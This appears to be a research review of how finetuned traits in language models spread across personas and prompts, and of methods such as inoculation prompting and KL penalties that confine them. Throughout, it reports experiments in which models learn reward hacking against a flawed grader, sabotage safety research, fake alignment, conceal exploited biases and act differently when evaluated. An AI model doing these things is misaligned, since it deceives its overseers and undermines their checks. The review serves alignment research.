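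The bottom row shows how much to trust the smaller differences. Aligning the echo with the amnesiac involved neither the prompt used in later training nor the default. It hardly changed the measured distance, but narrowness fell by 9 points for sycophancy and rose by 7.5 for reward hacking. Extra finetuning or ordinary variation between runs can apparently cause changes of that size. The reductions of about 20 points from aligning with the default are much larger, but many of the effects of the other targets are not.

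The goblin habit is a problem for the account. Alignment removed 94% of the playful mentor's distance from the default, but the narrowness of goblins fell only from 61.9 points to 51.3, compared with 16.6 for goblins trained under "You are a helpful assistant". Being close to the default by this measure was therefore not enough to make the habit spread. One possible reason is that the alignment used web text, so the model may have remained a playful mentor when answering actual requests. Another is that the word "nerdy" was still in the prompt as a convenient cue.

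### Special or merely central

The default might also matter only because it is close to everything else. Suppose behaviours spread between any two similar personas and the default happens to lie in the middle. For vectors scaled to length 1, the cosine distance is half the squared distance between them. If each persona differs from the default in its own unrelated direction, Pythagoras's theorem then gives

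distance between A and B ≈ distance from A to default + distance from B to default

The playful mentor started 0.0221 from the default. If a typical persona is 0.02 from the default (an invented figure), it is about 0.042 from the playful mentor. Aligning the playful mentor with the default halves that distance, to about 0.021. A theory with no privileged default would therefore predict both the correlation in the grid and the effect of alignment. It would also predict some benefit from aligning with the angel, which brought the playful mentor about halfway to the default.

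The grid could help separate these explanations, since each cell pairs one training prompt with one test prompt. If the default is special, distance from it should still predict spread after accounting for the distance between the two prompts. Zhao and colleagues don't report this analysis. The default may not be central, since Lu and colleagues found it near one end of the main direction along which characters differ. If that holds for these prompts too, a persona nearer the middle would be closer to most of the others, and the two explanations would predict the widest spread from different training prompts.

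Results from *Story Imprinting* favour similarity. In its experiment with bees and crows, the Assistant showed the helpful advisers' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive advisers' quirk about 10% of the time. With a dismissive system prompt, it showed the dismissive advisers' quirk more often than the helpful advisers'.

The experimenters also varied the similarity in steps. In another set of stories, the helpful, ordinary adviser had a rival who was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended each reply with a sentence in French. With no system prompt, the model mostly showed the ordinary adviser's quirk. When the system prompt asked for two of the rival's features, the rival's quirk became more common, and when it asked for all three, the ordinary adviser's quirk almost vanished.

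The effect can occur without a default assistant. The experimenters trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which has had no post-training, on the original kinds of stories. They then used example dialogues to give it the persona of either a helpful assistant or a grumpy friend called Fred. The assistant learned more from helpful characters, and Fred learned more from dismissive and sarcastic ones.

The helpful advisers' quirk appeared under the other personas less than it should have if training without a persona prompt mainly changed a shared default. But the stories gave each type of character its own quirk, so the test measured which of two learned habits would appear. A habit with no competitor might still spread from the default to every persona, as the goblin habit did.

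*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the default Assistant persona has a special role in a model's activations. It trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts preferences between tasks from the activations, on one persona and applied it to another. After accounting for the second persona's real preferences, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on and at 0.29 with those of the default. The correlation with the default was middling compared with those for other personas, and lower than that for a mathematician. This is only mild evidence against the idea that every persona is a thin layer over the Assistant, because a probe doesn't show what finetuning would change.

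Research on belief gives some support to the distinction between local and shared changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finetuned Llama-3.3-70B to adopt a persona, which changed what the model said but hardly changed how its activations represented truth. Falsehoods that people of the persona's era believed moved only 0.05 towards the region for true statements, and the model defended them 14.2% of the time. In emergently misaligned models, falsehoods associated with historical evil moved 0.28, and the models defended them 56% of the time. Some finetuning therefore seems to teach a role, while other finetuning also changes what the model represents as true, though the two tests used different falsehoods.

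### What distance can predict

The grid covers two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated it on a model the size of ChatGPT. A larger model might have more distinct personas, or a default persona that more training has strengthened.

It also covers only fixed system prompts. Zhao and colleagues point out that a context can build up over several turns or come from the user's framing or a document. Such contexts can also limit where a behaviour appears. When Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, the model gave some misaligned answers to a user bored on a fishing trip but none to a user bored on a road trip. It is unclear what the persona distance between those two requests would be, or whether it would predict the difference in answers.

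Even for system prompts, Zhao and colleagues present distance as a way to rank training contexts, not to estimate how far a behaviour will spread, because spread also depends on the behaviour. The playful mentor's distance from the default was 0.0221 for every behaviour, but narrowness ranged from 18.5 points for reward hacking to 61.9 for goblins.

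## Keeping a behaviour inside its training context

Training under a distant persona tends to confine everything the model learns to that persona. Developers usually want to confine only the unwanted part of the training and have the useful part work everywhere. Several methods have been designed for this, and their results also test the theories, which give different predictions about which methods should work.

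### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting is the best-known method. The developer starts with examples that show both a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, and adds to each one an instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour. The developer then finetunes as usual and removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model learned to do both. When every training example included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered ordinary requests in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to capitalise instead, the model often answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

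They also tried the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art. The prompt greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, even without the prompt, so the inoculation had reduced only the broader change.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) targeted the trained behaviour itself in four settings: code that passes only the visible test, restaurant ratings based on a misleading cue, agreement with users' wrong answers, and abusive replies in online arguments. All the training solutions in the coding setting passed only the visible test, but the finetuned model still did better than the original with two of the four inoculation prompts the researchers tried.

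Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's production reinforcement learning in November 2025. They trained models on coding tasks with exploitable scoring, and the models that learned to cheat also started sabotaging safety research and pretending to be aligned. With a system prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but Dubiński and colleagues report that the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude.

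*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and five training runs per condition. Inoculated models that learned to cheat scored about the same for misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. The paper also cites a replication from the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit, so the effect may depend a lot on the setup.

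### Three explanations

One explanation is about character and follows from the persona selection model: an assistant that cheats when told to is merely obedient.

Another is about training pressure. Because training steps shrink as an answer becomes more probable, a prompt that makes the behaviour likely leaves little to learn. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time by default and 90% of the time when instructed to, and finetuning raises the rate in training to 99%. That takes 9.2 logits without the instruction but only 2.4 with it. If 80% of the change carries over to ordinary conversations, the misbehaviour rate there reaches 94% without inoculation and 6% with it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures the prompt's contribution as

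log p(response | request, instruction) − log p(response | request)

and training has to supply only what is left over.

The least favourable explanation is that the prompt is just a cue. On this account, the model learns the bad behaviour in full but shows it only when the cue is present, and any distinctive text would work as the cue.

| Explanation | Irrelevant training prompt | Many paraphrases instead of one prompt | Test prompts that resemble the training prompt |
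|---|---|---|---|
| Character | No protection | Protection remains | Behaviour returns only if the prompt makes it appropriate |
| Pressure | No protection | Protection remains if the paraphrases elicit the behaviour equally well | Little more misbehaviour than in the original model |
| Cue | Full protection | Weaker protection | Behaviour returns, even under a prompt with the opposite meaning |

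### Irrelevant and reworded prompts

Irrelevant prompts mostly fail, which counts against the cue explanation. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo prompt that closely resembled one of their effective prompts but didn't mention errors in the code, and it gave no protection. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, unrelated instructions also did much worse than relevant ones. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on openly evil answers and found that random sentences left 97% of the resulting evil in place and neutral instructions left 95%.

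Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a trait from appearing once the prompt is removed. They argue that this confounds experiments on inoculation, because adding any prompt during training makes the test context less like the training context. Adding a prompt can also suppress the trait the developer wanted to keep. Grant and colleagues saw some of this effect too. When they also changed the system prompt between training and testing, most of the evil behaviour that had survived inoculation disappeared. Several irrelevant prompts also reduced it.

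The pressure explanation predicts that the best inoculation prompts are those that most strongly elicit the behaviour before training. In four of their five tests, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour and how well it worked as an inoculation. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the original model cheat, yet some still worked. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a prompt could raise the probability of cheating from one in a billion to one in ten thousand without producing a visible case. Loss is a more sensitive measure, and Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts lowered the average loss on the evil answers from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.83.

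Results with paraphrased prompts support the cue explanation. When Grant and colleagues trained a model on sycophantic answers without inoculation, it scored 94.1 out of 100 for sycophancy. Using a single fixed prompt throughout training reduced this to 5.6 on average, but drawing at random from three prompts reduced it only to 41.1. If only the prompt's meaning mattered, wording it three ways should have worked about as well. Riché and Warncke likewise found that rephrasing the prompt often restored the wanted trait but tended to bring back the unwanted one too.

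Wording also matters in ways that explanations based on character or a simple cue would not predict. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

### When the behaviour comes back

Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for when a model passes standard tests but misbehaves in contexts resembling its training. It also occurs without inoculation. They finetuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, and the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With a system prompt that asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 25.0%. A mixture with only 20% insecure code gave 22.3%.

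Even benign prompts can elicit misaligned answers after inoculation. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt gave misaligned answers when a system prompt asked for honesty or truth-seeking. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one finetuned on secure code.

The clearest case uses a dataset that teaches a model to answer as Hitler when a request has a certain format. Without inoculation, the finetuned models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. With no system prompt, seven claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time. Under the training instruction, the rate was near 100%, excluding one model in which inoculation failed. The models also claimed to be Hitler at substantial rates under an instruction *never*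 to adopt unexpected characters, though the rates varied greatly between training runs. The character explanation does not explain well why the behaviour appeared under that instruction.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result with an invented token as the training cue. Negating the prompt, or replacing the token with English synonyms, often brought the misalignment back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tries to avoid this with a learned label that affects the model's activations in a way typed text can't reproduce. For reward hacking, no typed prompt restored much of the behaviour, but the method failed on two other tasks.

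In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) asked what the effective prompts have in common. They inoculated two Qwen2.5 models on five harmful datasets, then tested them under a wide range of system prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, misalignment averaged 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% under the original inoculation prompt. For each test prompt, they measured the similarity between the model's activations just before answering and the average during training, and compared this with the similarity of the prompts' texts.

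| Behaviour and model | Rank correlation with activation similarity | Rank correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

This looks like the distance account again, but the distance that matters is inside the model rather than between the texts. The figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation and used each prompt's misalignment rate without subtracting the original model's. Some test prompts directly request bad advice, which would produce misbehaviour even without the finetuning.

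How much misalignment returns under the inoculation prompt still depends on how strongly training pushes the model to change. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using either its own answers, written under the inoculation prompt, or answers written by Qwen3-32B. When they tested it under that prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own text, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The model's own answers were already likely under the prompt, so it had less to learn. In two other models, conditional misalignment was higher when the training data was less probable. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% when the experimenters removed it.

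These results help explain why inoculation worked at Anthropic but failed elsewhere, because Anthropic used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own responses, and its runs included reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried finetuning on old responses rewritten to include an inoculation prompt, but misalignment persisted, especially in tasks where the model acts as an agent.

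The most plausible reading combines the pressure and cue explanations. The more strongly the prompt elicits the behaviour, the less the model has left to learn, and some of what it does learn becomes tied to the prompt.

### Inoculation by other means

If the pressure explanation is right, inoculation shouldn't need a prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, froze it, and left it attached while they trained a second adapter on the mixed data. They then discarded the first adapter. Anthropic's "vaccine" against evil uses the same idea, but with an activation vector instead of an adapter.

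The method worked even for behaviours that no prompt could elicit. In one test, the model trained on French text written in an invented cipher and learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher. Ordinary inoculation failed there because the model couldn't use the cipher on request. The simplest version of the method also left fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompts did. A frozen adapter changes the activations, so it could serve as a cue, but users can't type it.

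Jose and Stastny tested the character explanation by changing what cheating means to a model before training it to cheat. They finetuned Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws in tests. The model's answers then endorsed this view, even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained to cheat without the documents.

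The character explanation predicts the opposite, if the model really held the belief. Jose and Stastny suspect it didn't, at least not deeply enough to override the association it learned in pretraining between cheating and bad character. Documents that linked cheating to a new trait, a preference for consequentialist ethics, did influence what the model learned from later training.

A more direct approach is to show the model where the behaviour should stop. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, took the 5% of examples that showed only the wanted trait, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data, and placed them under varied prompts that didn't request the unwanted trait. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. In all six combinations of model and traits, this reduced the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts, and on average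 it preserved more of the wanted one. Repeating the same examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the varied prompts mattered as well as the repetition.

This result is expected if underdetermination causes the spread, because the clean examples contradict the policy of misbehaving everywhere. Adding clean examples worked much better than adding good advice from other fields did for Soligo and colleagues. One likely reason is that the inoculation prompt gave the model an easy feature for telling the two kinds of example apart.

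### Penalising changes to the default persona

Zhao and colleagues propose a method based on their persona hierarchy model, called persona-preserving regularisation. If behaviours spread by changing a shared default persona, then holding that persona still should confine them. For supervised finetuning, they minimise

total loss = loss on the training examples + KL(original model ‖ finetuned model, both with no system prompt)

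The KL term penalises divergence only when there is no system prompt, so the model can change freely under the training prompt. Soligo and colleagues used a similar penalty on other topics to confine bad advice to medicine.

Zhao and colleagues trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", from which the goblin behaviour had spread widely. Each table cell gives the rate under that prompt, followed by the average rate under the other prompts.

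| Model and behaviour | Ordinary finetuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% / 39.4% | 61.0% / 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% / 69.5% | 74.2% / 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% / 50.5% | 64.0% / 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% / 87.1% | 86.7% / 24.5% |

The penalty greatly reduced the spread and barely weakened the trained behaviour. Mixing in responses that the original model had written with no system prompt worked about as well.

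The results fit the hierarchy model, but gradient overlap predicts them too, as the earlier example of the nerd and the comedian showed. A sharper test would be to apply the same penalty under another persona, such as the angel, where the hierarchy model predicts that it would confine the behaviour much less.

The penalty works even though the training prompt and the default are so similar. The model can evidently learn to tell "You are a helpful assistant" from no system prompt when the loss requires it. So although a behaviour is likely to spread when its training prompt is close to the default, that closeness doesn't make it hard to confine.

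### Why reinforcement learning gave a different pattern

For reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader accepted any test function that ran without an error, including one the model had written itself to check nothing. Training used a system prompt that described a programmer. They added a similar penalty, with the divergence reversed and a weight of 0.05, on responses that the current model wrote with no system prompt:

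total loss = reinforcement learning loss + 0.05 × KL(current model ‖ original model, both with no system prompt)

They compared this with the ordinary policy penalty, which limits changes under the training prompt itself, and with inoculation, which replaced the programmer prompt during training with one that encouraged hacking. They also tested with no system prompt, with a helpful-assistant prompt and with one that forbade hacking.

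| Training | Hacking, programmer prompt | Hacking, other prompts | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Accuracy, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 38.0% | 37.3–43.3% |
| Standard | 49.8% | 41.8–54.7% | 45.4% | 43.3–44.0% |
| Ordinary policy penalty | 0% | 0% | 40.7% | 38.9–42.0% |
| Inoculation | 42.7% | 23.3–45.1% | 39.1% | 37.8–40.0% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 0.2% | 0% | 44.2% | 42.7–45.1% |

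The persona-preserving penalty nearly eliminated hacking and kept most of the accuracy gain. The ordinary penalty also stopped the hacking, but it held the model so close to its starting point that accuracy hardly improved. Accuracy varied by up to about 6 points between runs, so the hacking result is much more reliable than the accuracy ranking.

In supervised training, the penalty confined reward hacking to the training prompt, but here, in reinforcement learning, it prevented hacking under that prompt too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised examples demonstrate the behaviour at every step, whatever the penalty does elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find an exploit by chance before the grader can reward it. If the penalty makes the exploit rarer with no system prompt, and some of that effect carries over to the programmer prompt, the model may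 not try the exploit often enough to learn it.

The form of the penalty may explain why accuracy survived. The reversed divergence is very large when the finetuned model often gives responses that the original model almost never gave. If the original model used the exploit once in 10,000 responses, raising that to half of all responses would add at least 3.9 to the divergence. Raising accuracy from 43% to 45% could in principle add less than 0.001, because the original model already solved many problems correctly and didn't need unfamiliar behaviour to improve.

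Inoculation's poor result here is consistent with Anthropic's result. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured whether cheating led to broader misalignment, and their inoculated models still cheated, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured the cheating itself. A prompt that encourages hacking also makes the model more likely to discover the exploit. This is harmless in supervised training, where the examples are fixed, but counterproductive when the model generates its own examples.

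A penalty on default behaviour won't suit every purpose. Riché and colleagues tested a related KL penalty on ordinary conversations in nine setups, and on average it performed worst of the methods they compared. They wanted one trait to spread and another not to, but a penalty on every change to the model's ordinary answers applies to both. Zhao and colleagues had an easier problem, because nobody needed the goblins elsewhere and the gains in programming required little change to the default persona.

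## Whether skills and facts cross personas as traits do

Methods such as inoculation prompting are useful only if the skills a model learns still work once the training prompt is gone.

The persona selection model gives some reason to expect skills and facts to cross personas. Marks and colleagues compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know better. Traits belong to the character, but the author's knowledge limits what any character can get right. Training the model to play chess should therefore help every character who is meant to play well, while making one character rude needn't affect the others. There may be exceptions, because an author can also write a character who knows less than the author does, such as one whose knowledge stops in 2020.

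Gradient overlap gives no general reason for skills to cross personas more freely than traits do. The formula for how much a training step under one prompt carries over to another is the same whether the score measures mentions of goblins or correct chess moves. Skills would cross more freely only if their gradients overlapped more between prompts. Chess gradients may do so, because the board position is the same whatever the system prompt, but someone would have to measure the overlap to find out.

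### Swapping the styles of two tasks

A 2026 experiment tested the divide with styles of answering instead of full personas. The experimenter trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on two tasks at once, with an instruction to answer each in a different style. In the test, the model had to do each task in the style it had learned for the other. There were three tasks, chosen because the model should have had little ability at them beforehand:

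- **Table lookup.** The prompt contains one table that turns Greek letters into numbers and another that turns numbers into colours. Given two letters, the model must look up their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger and name the matching colour. The instructions never mention subtraction, and the tables change in every example.
- **Recent facts.** The model answers questions about events in 2024, from a set of 1,429.
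- **Chess puzzles.** The model sees a position and the opponent's first move, and must find the best continuation.

The main measure, the performance gap, is 0 if the model does equally well in both styles and 1 if it can't do the task at all in the untrained one. The simplest formula with those endpoints is

performance gap = 1 − (accuracy in the other style / accuracy in the trained style)

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly in bold and 60% in plain text would have a gap of 0.25.

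| Pair of styles | Table lookup and recent facts | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Bold or plain text | Almost complete transfer | Substantial gap |
| Hedging or confident tone | Almost complete transfer | Substantial gap, larger late in training |
| Step-by-step reasoning or a bare answer | Steadily growing gap on facts learned with reasoning | Almost no usable results |

The results for the first two tasks fit a common store of knowledge. The gap for reasoning is only weak evidence against it, because reasoning is part of how the model reaches an answer. A model that has always written a few sentences before naming a politician may have learned to produce the name only after those sentences. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) describe a similar limit, unrelated to personas, in *Taken out of context*. A model finetuned on a sentence saying that a man was mayor of a town didn't give his name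 when completing a sentence that began with "the mayor of" that town.

The chess result is more troubling, because bold type should have no bearing on chess skill. For about the first 5,000 steps, the model improved in both styles, though more slowly in the untrained one. After that, its performance in the untrained style fell. Harder skills may become more entangled with the style of training. But chess answers are also longer, so small errors add up. Suppose that changing the style lowers the chance of getting each part of an answer right from 98% to 93%. The chance of getting the whole answer right then falls by 5 percentage points for an answer with one part and by 21 for an answer with five, even though the style has the same effect on each part.

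The experimenter is cautious about these results because they come from toy tasks and supervised training, whereas companies mostly teach difficult skills through reinforcement learning. Half of the questions about 2024 were also within gpt-oss-120b's existing knowledge, so for those the training may have taught it nothing new.

### When a style sticks to the task

The models also increasingly ignored the requested style. The experimenter tracked adherence, the share of test answers that followed the swapped instruction, and discarded results once it fell below 50%. For bold and plain text on chess, this left usable results for only about 1,000 steps.

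Low adherence can make transfer look better than it is. If the model ignores a request for plain text and answers in bold, the test measures its accuracy in the trained style. With adherence at 50%, a measured gap of 0.1 could mean a gap of 0.2 among the answers that changed style. The nearly complete transfer between bold and plain text is therefore weak evidence.

This happened because the training data fit two rules equally well. If every lookup example asks for bold and every factual example asks for plain text, the model can learn either "use bold when the prompt requests it" or "use bold for lookups". It often learned the second rule, and in some cases adherence fell to zero. First teaching the model to associate the styles with named characters didn't help. Inoculation could fail in the same way if a model trained to cheat on request learned to cheat on all coding tasks and behave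 well on everything else.

In this other form of spread, the style stayed with its task but persisted under a system prompt that asked for the opposite. It would therefore have seemed broad in a test that varied only the system prompt, and narrow in one that varied only the task.

### Facts learned from documents

Facts can cross a much larger change of context. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented articles and textbook passages written as if a false claim were true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. No assistant speaks in these documents, yet the finetuned Assistant used the claim when writing code for a smart oven. Its belief fell only slightly when it was told in a system prompt that it had just been finetuned on something false and should rely on common sense. Beliefs that contradict basic science were less robust. A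 model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

Slocum and colleagues' method suggests that a fact can spread to more contexts than the habit of mentioning it. They began each document with a short tag and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. These steps made the model less prone to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations, but it still used the claim where relevant, even though users never typed the tag. They used both steps together, so the web pages may account for most of the effect.

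The source seems to matter less when a model learns a claim than when it picks up a habit. *Story Imprinting* cites Slocum and colleagues as finding that the credibility of the people behind a claim had little effect on whether the model adopted it. In the paper's own experiments with stories, by contrast, the Assistant showed the quirk of advisers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and that of other advisers 21.7% of the time. The persona selection model would predict this difference, since a fact is about the world and a quirk is about a type of person.

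However, Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported one claim, while the stories set two quirks against each other. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 conflicting descriptions from two invented news outlets, one of which matched the rest of the data more often. When that outlet was right 75% of the time, the model followed it in 92% of cases. So sources can matter for facts too, at least when they disagree. The results for moral opinions were more like those for quirks. In *Story Imprinting*, finetuning on stories in which characters from elite universities argued for prioritising future generations raised the share of such answers to 54.8%, compared with 27.5% when the universities were assigned at random.

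*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that personas can share knowledge. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal this. They then trained an "honest persona" into an adapter that stays off until the main model has answered. This persona reviewed the answer and could reveal the invented biases that the main model had learned to exploit. The method was 96% accurate on the auditing benchmark. Training the main model to conceal its knowledge therefore didn't prevent the honest persona from using it. However, the honest persona had access to the main model's internal states from the conversation, which a persona assigned at the start of a new conversation wouldn't have.

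### Making knowledge depend on the prompt

Personas don't have to share facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents describing up to 10,000 false facts, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge, without citing the prompt. On simple questions about facts absent from training, it did so 9% of the time before finetuning, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

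The fact in the tag helps predict the document that follows, so the training loss rewards reading the prompt, unlike in ordinary finetuning under one fixed prompt. When users challenged these facts, the model gave them up more readily than models that had learned a single fact from documents without the tag. Sutradhar and Roger looked inside the model for words such as "false" and "wrong" and found little sign that it was internally rejecting the facts. A further round of reinforcement learning made it cite the prompt less, but that training rewarded nearly what the main test measured, so the improvement is harder to trust.

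This shows that a model can learn to make its knowledge conditional, but it doesn't show that a fact learned under one persona is missing under another, because the prompt supplied the fact again in every test.

### From statements to behaviour

Learning facts about a character may change how a model plays that character. Berglund and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The descriptions contained no example answers. The researchers then asked the model how Pangolin would respond to an ordinary English question, without mentioning German.

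Berglund and colleagues trained a model on one description of each chatbot, repeated 300 times. The model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, which they didn't consider distinguishable from the original model's 2%. When they used 300 paraphrases of each description instead, accuracy rose to 17%. Even small models could recite the descriptions given enough data, but they were worse at acting on them. When the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two facts, the best accuracy was 9%.

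These are old models, but the effect has since appeared in a more practical setting. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron, an Nvidia model, on documents about itself. According to the documents, the model adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only when someone is evaluating it. After training, the model added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

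Marks and colleagues explain both results by treating a statement about a character as evidence about that character, just like a demonstration. Gradient overlap is consistent with both results, but it gives no obvious reason to expect an English sentence about German to make German answers more likely under one character's name.

A follow-up by Berglund and colleagues is harder for the persona account to explain. They trained LLaMA-7B on the descriptions, then used reinforcement learning on film reviews under a prompt that called for Pangolin. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 for writing in German. After 500 steps, the model trained on the description of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time, while a model without that training never received the bonus. Rewarding the behaviour also spread it beyond the character described, as the first model then tended to answer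 in German when the prompt named other chatbots.

### Knowing the rules without following them

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested statements against demonstrations on a much larger scale. They invented a world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, either by following a seven-clause charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then finetuned it on demonstrations of five of the clauses.

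The model followed the two remaining clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model given unrelated text. In Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The documents included some worked examples of those two clauses, and the benefit shrank in both models when Baines and colleagues replaced the examples with descriptions. In a second setting that used an invented version of Python, finetuning on half of the rules made models follow the other half less often than before.

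Finetuning changed the model's obedience to the charter much more than its knowledge of it. In another version, the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice in every finetuning example. When the two later conflicted, the GLM model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour the cheaper crew cut this to 13%, but in conversation the model still recited the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before. Most conditions had only one training run, and none involved a change of persona. Even so, the model's actions changed while what it said about its character stayed much the same, so tests of stated knowledge would have missed the change.

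### A skill and a trait in the same training

The reinforcement learning experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the closest to a direct comparison, because the model learned both to solve programming problems and to cheat on them in the same runs. The table lists the changes by test prompt.

| System prompt in the test | Gain in accuracy, in points | Rise in cheating, in points | Gain in accuracy with the persona-preserving penalty, in points |
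|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer (used in training) | 7.4 | 49.8 | 6.2 |
| None | 0.0 | 41.8 | 1.8 |
| Helpful assistant | 6.0 | 54.7 | 5.4 |
| Cheating forbidden | 4.7 | 53.6 | 5.6 |

In ordinary training, about half of the accuracy gain carried over to the other prompts on average, along with all of the cheating. A simple divide between skills and traits predicts the reverse. The accuracy figures are noisy enough that the skill may have crossed completely, but nothing here suggests that it crossed more easily than the trait. The results with the penalty, in the last column, are more encouraging. The penalty prevented nearly all of the cheating, while roughly two-thirds of the accuracy gain still reached the other prompts.

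Cheating is also partly a skill. The original model may not have known how to exploit the grader. After training, it both knew how and was inclined to do it, and the cheating rate can't distinguish the two effects. A cleaner comparison would teach a model a new fact and an unrelated habit under one persona, then test for both under others. Nobody seems to have published one, so the evidence for a general divide still comes mostly from comparing experiments that used different models, prompts and measures.

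## How spread grows with learning, and which layers matter

Most of the experiments so far measured spread once, at the end of training. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to many different degrees, then plotted how common a trait was outside the training topic against how common it was inside it. The points fell close to a straight line, which was largely the same across models. If this holds widely, a developer could measure an unwanted trait on one topic and estimate how common it is on another.

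They call this persona generalisation, but no prompt assigns a persona in their experiments. Instead, the topic of the user's question changes between training and testing.

### The probit line

The line appears after a change of scale. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Like log-odds, this stretches the ends of the scale, so moving from 98% to 99% counts for more than moving from 50% to 51%. The fitted relationship is

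Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

The slope β is how much the out-of-domain rate changes for each step in the in-domain rate, and the intercept α sets the out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 50%. The table uses an invented intercept of −0.5 and two slopes that the study found by training on medical advice in different ways and testing on DIY.

| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.63 | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.37 |
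|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

With the same intercept, a lower slope means less spread when the trait's rate in the training domain is above 50%, and more spread when it is below 50%.

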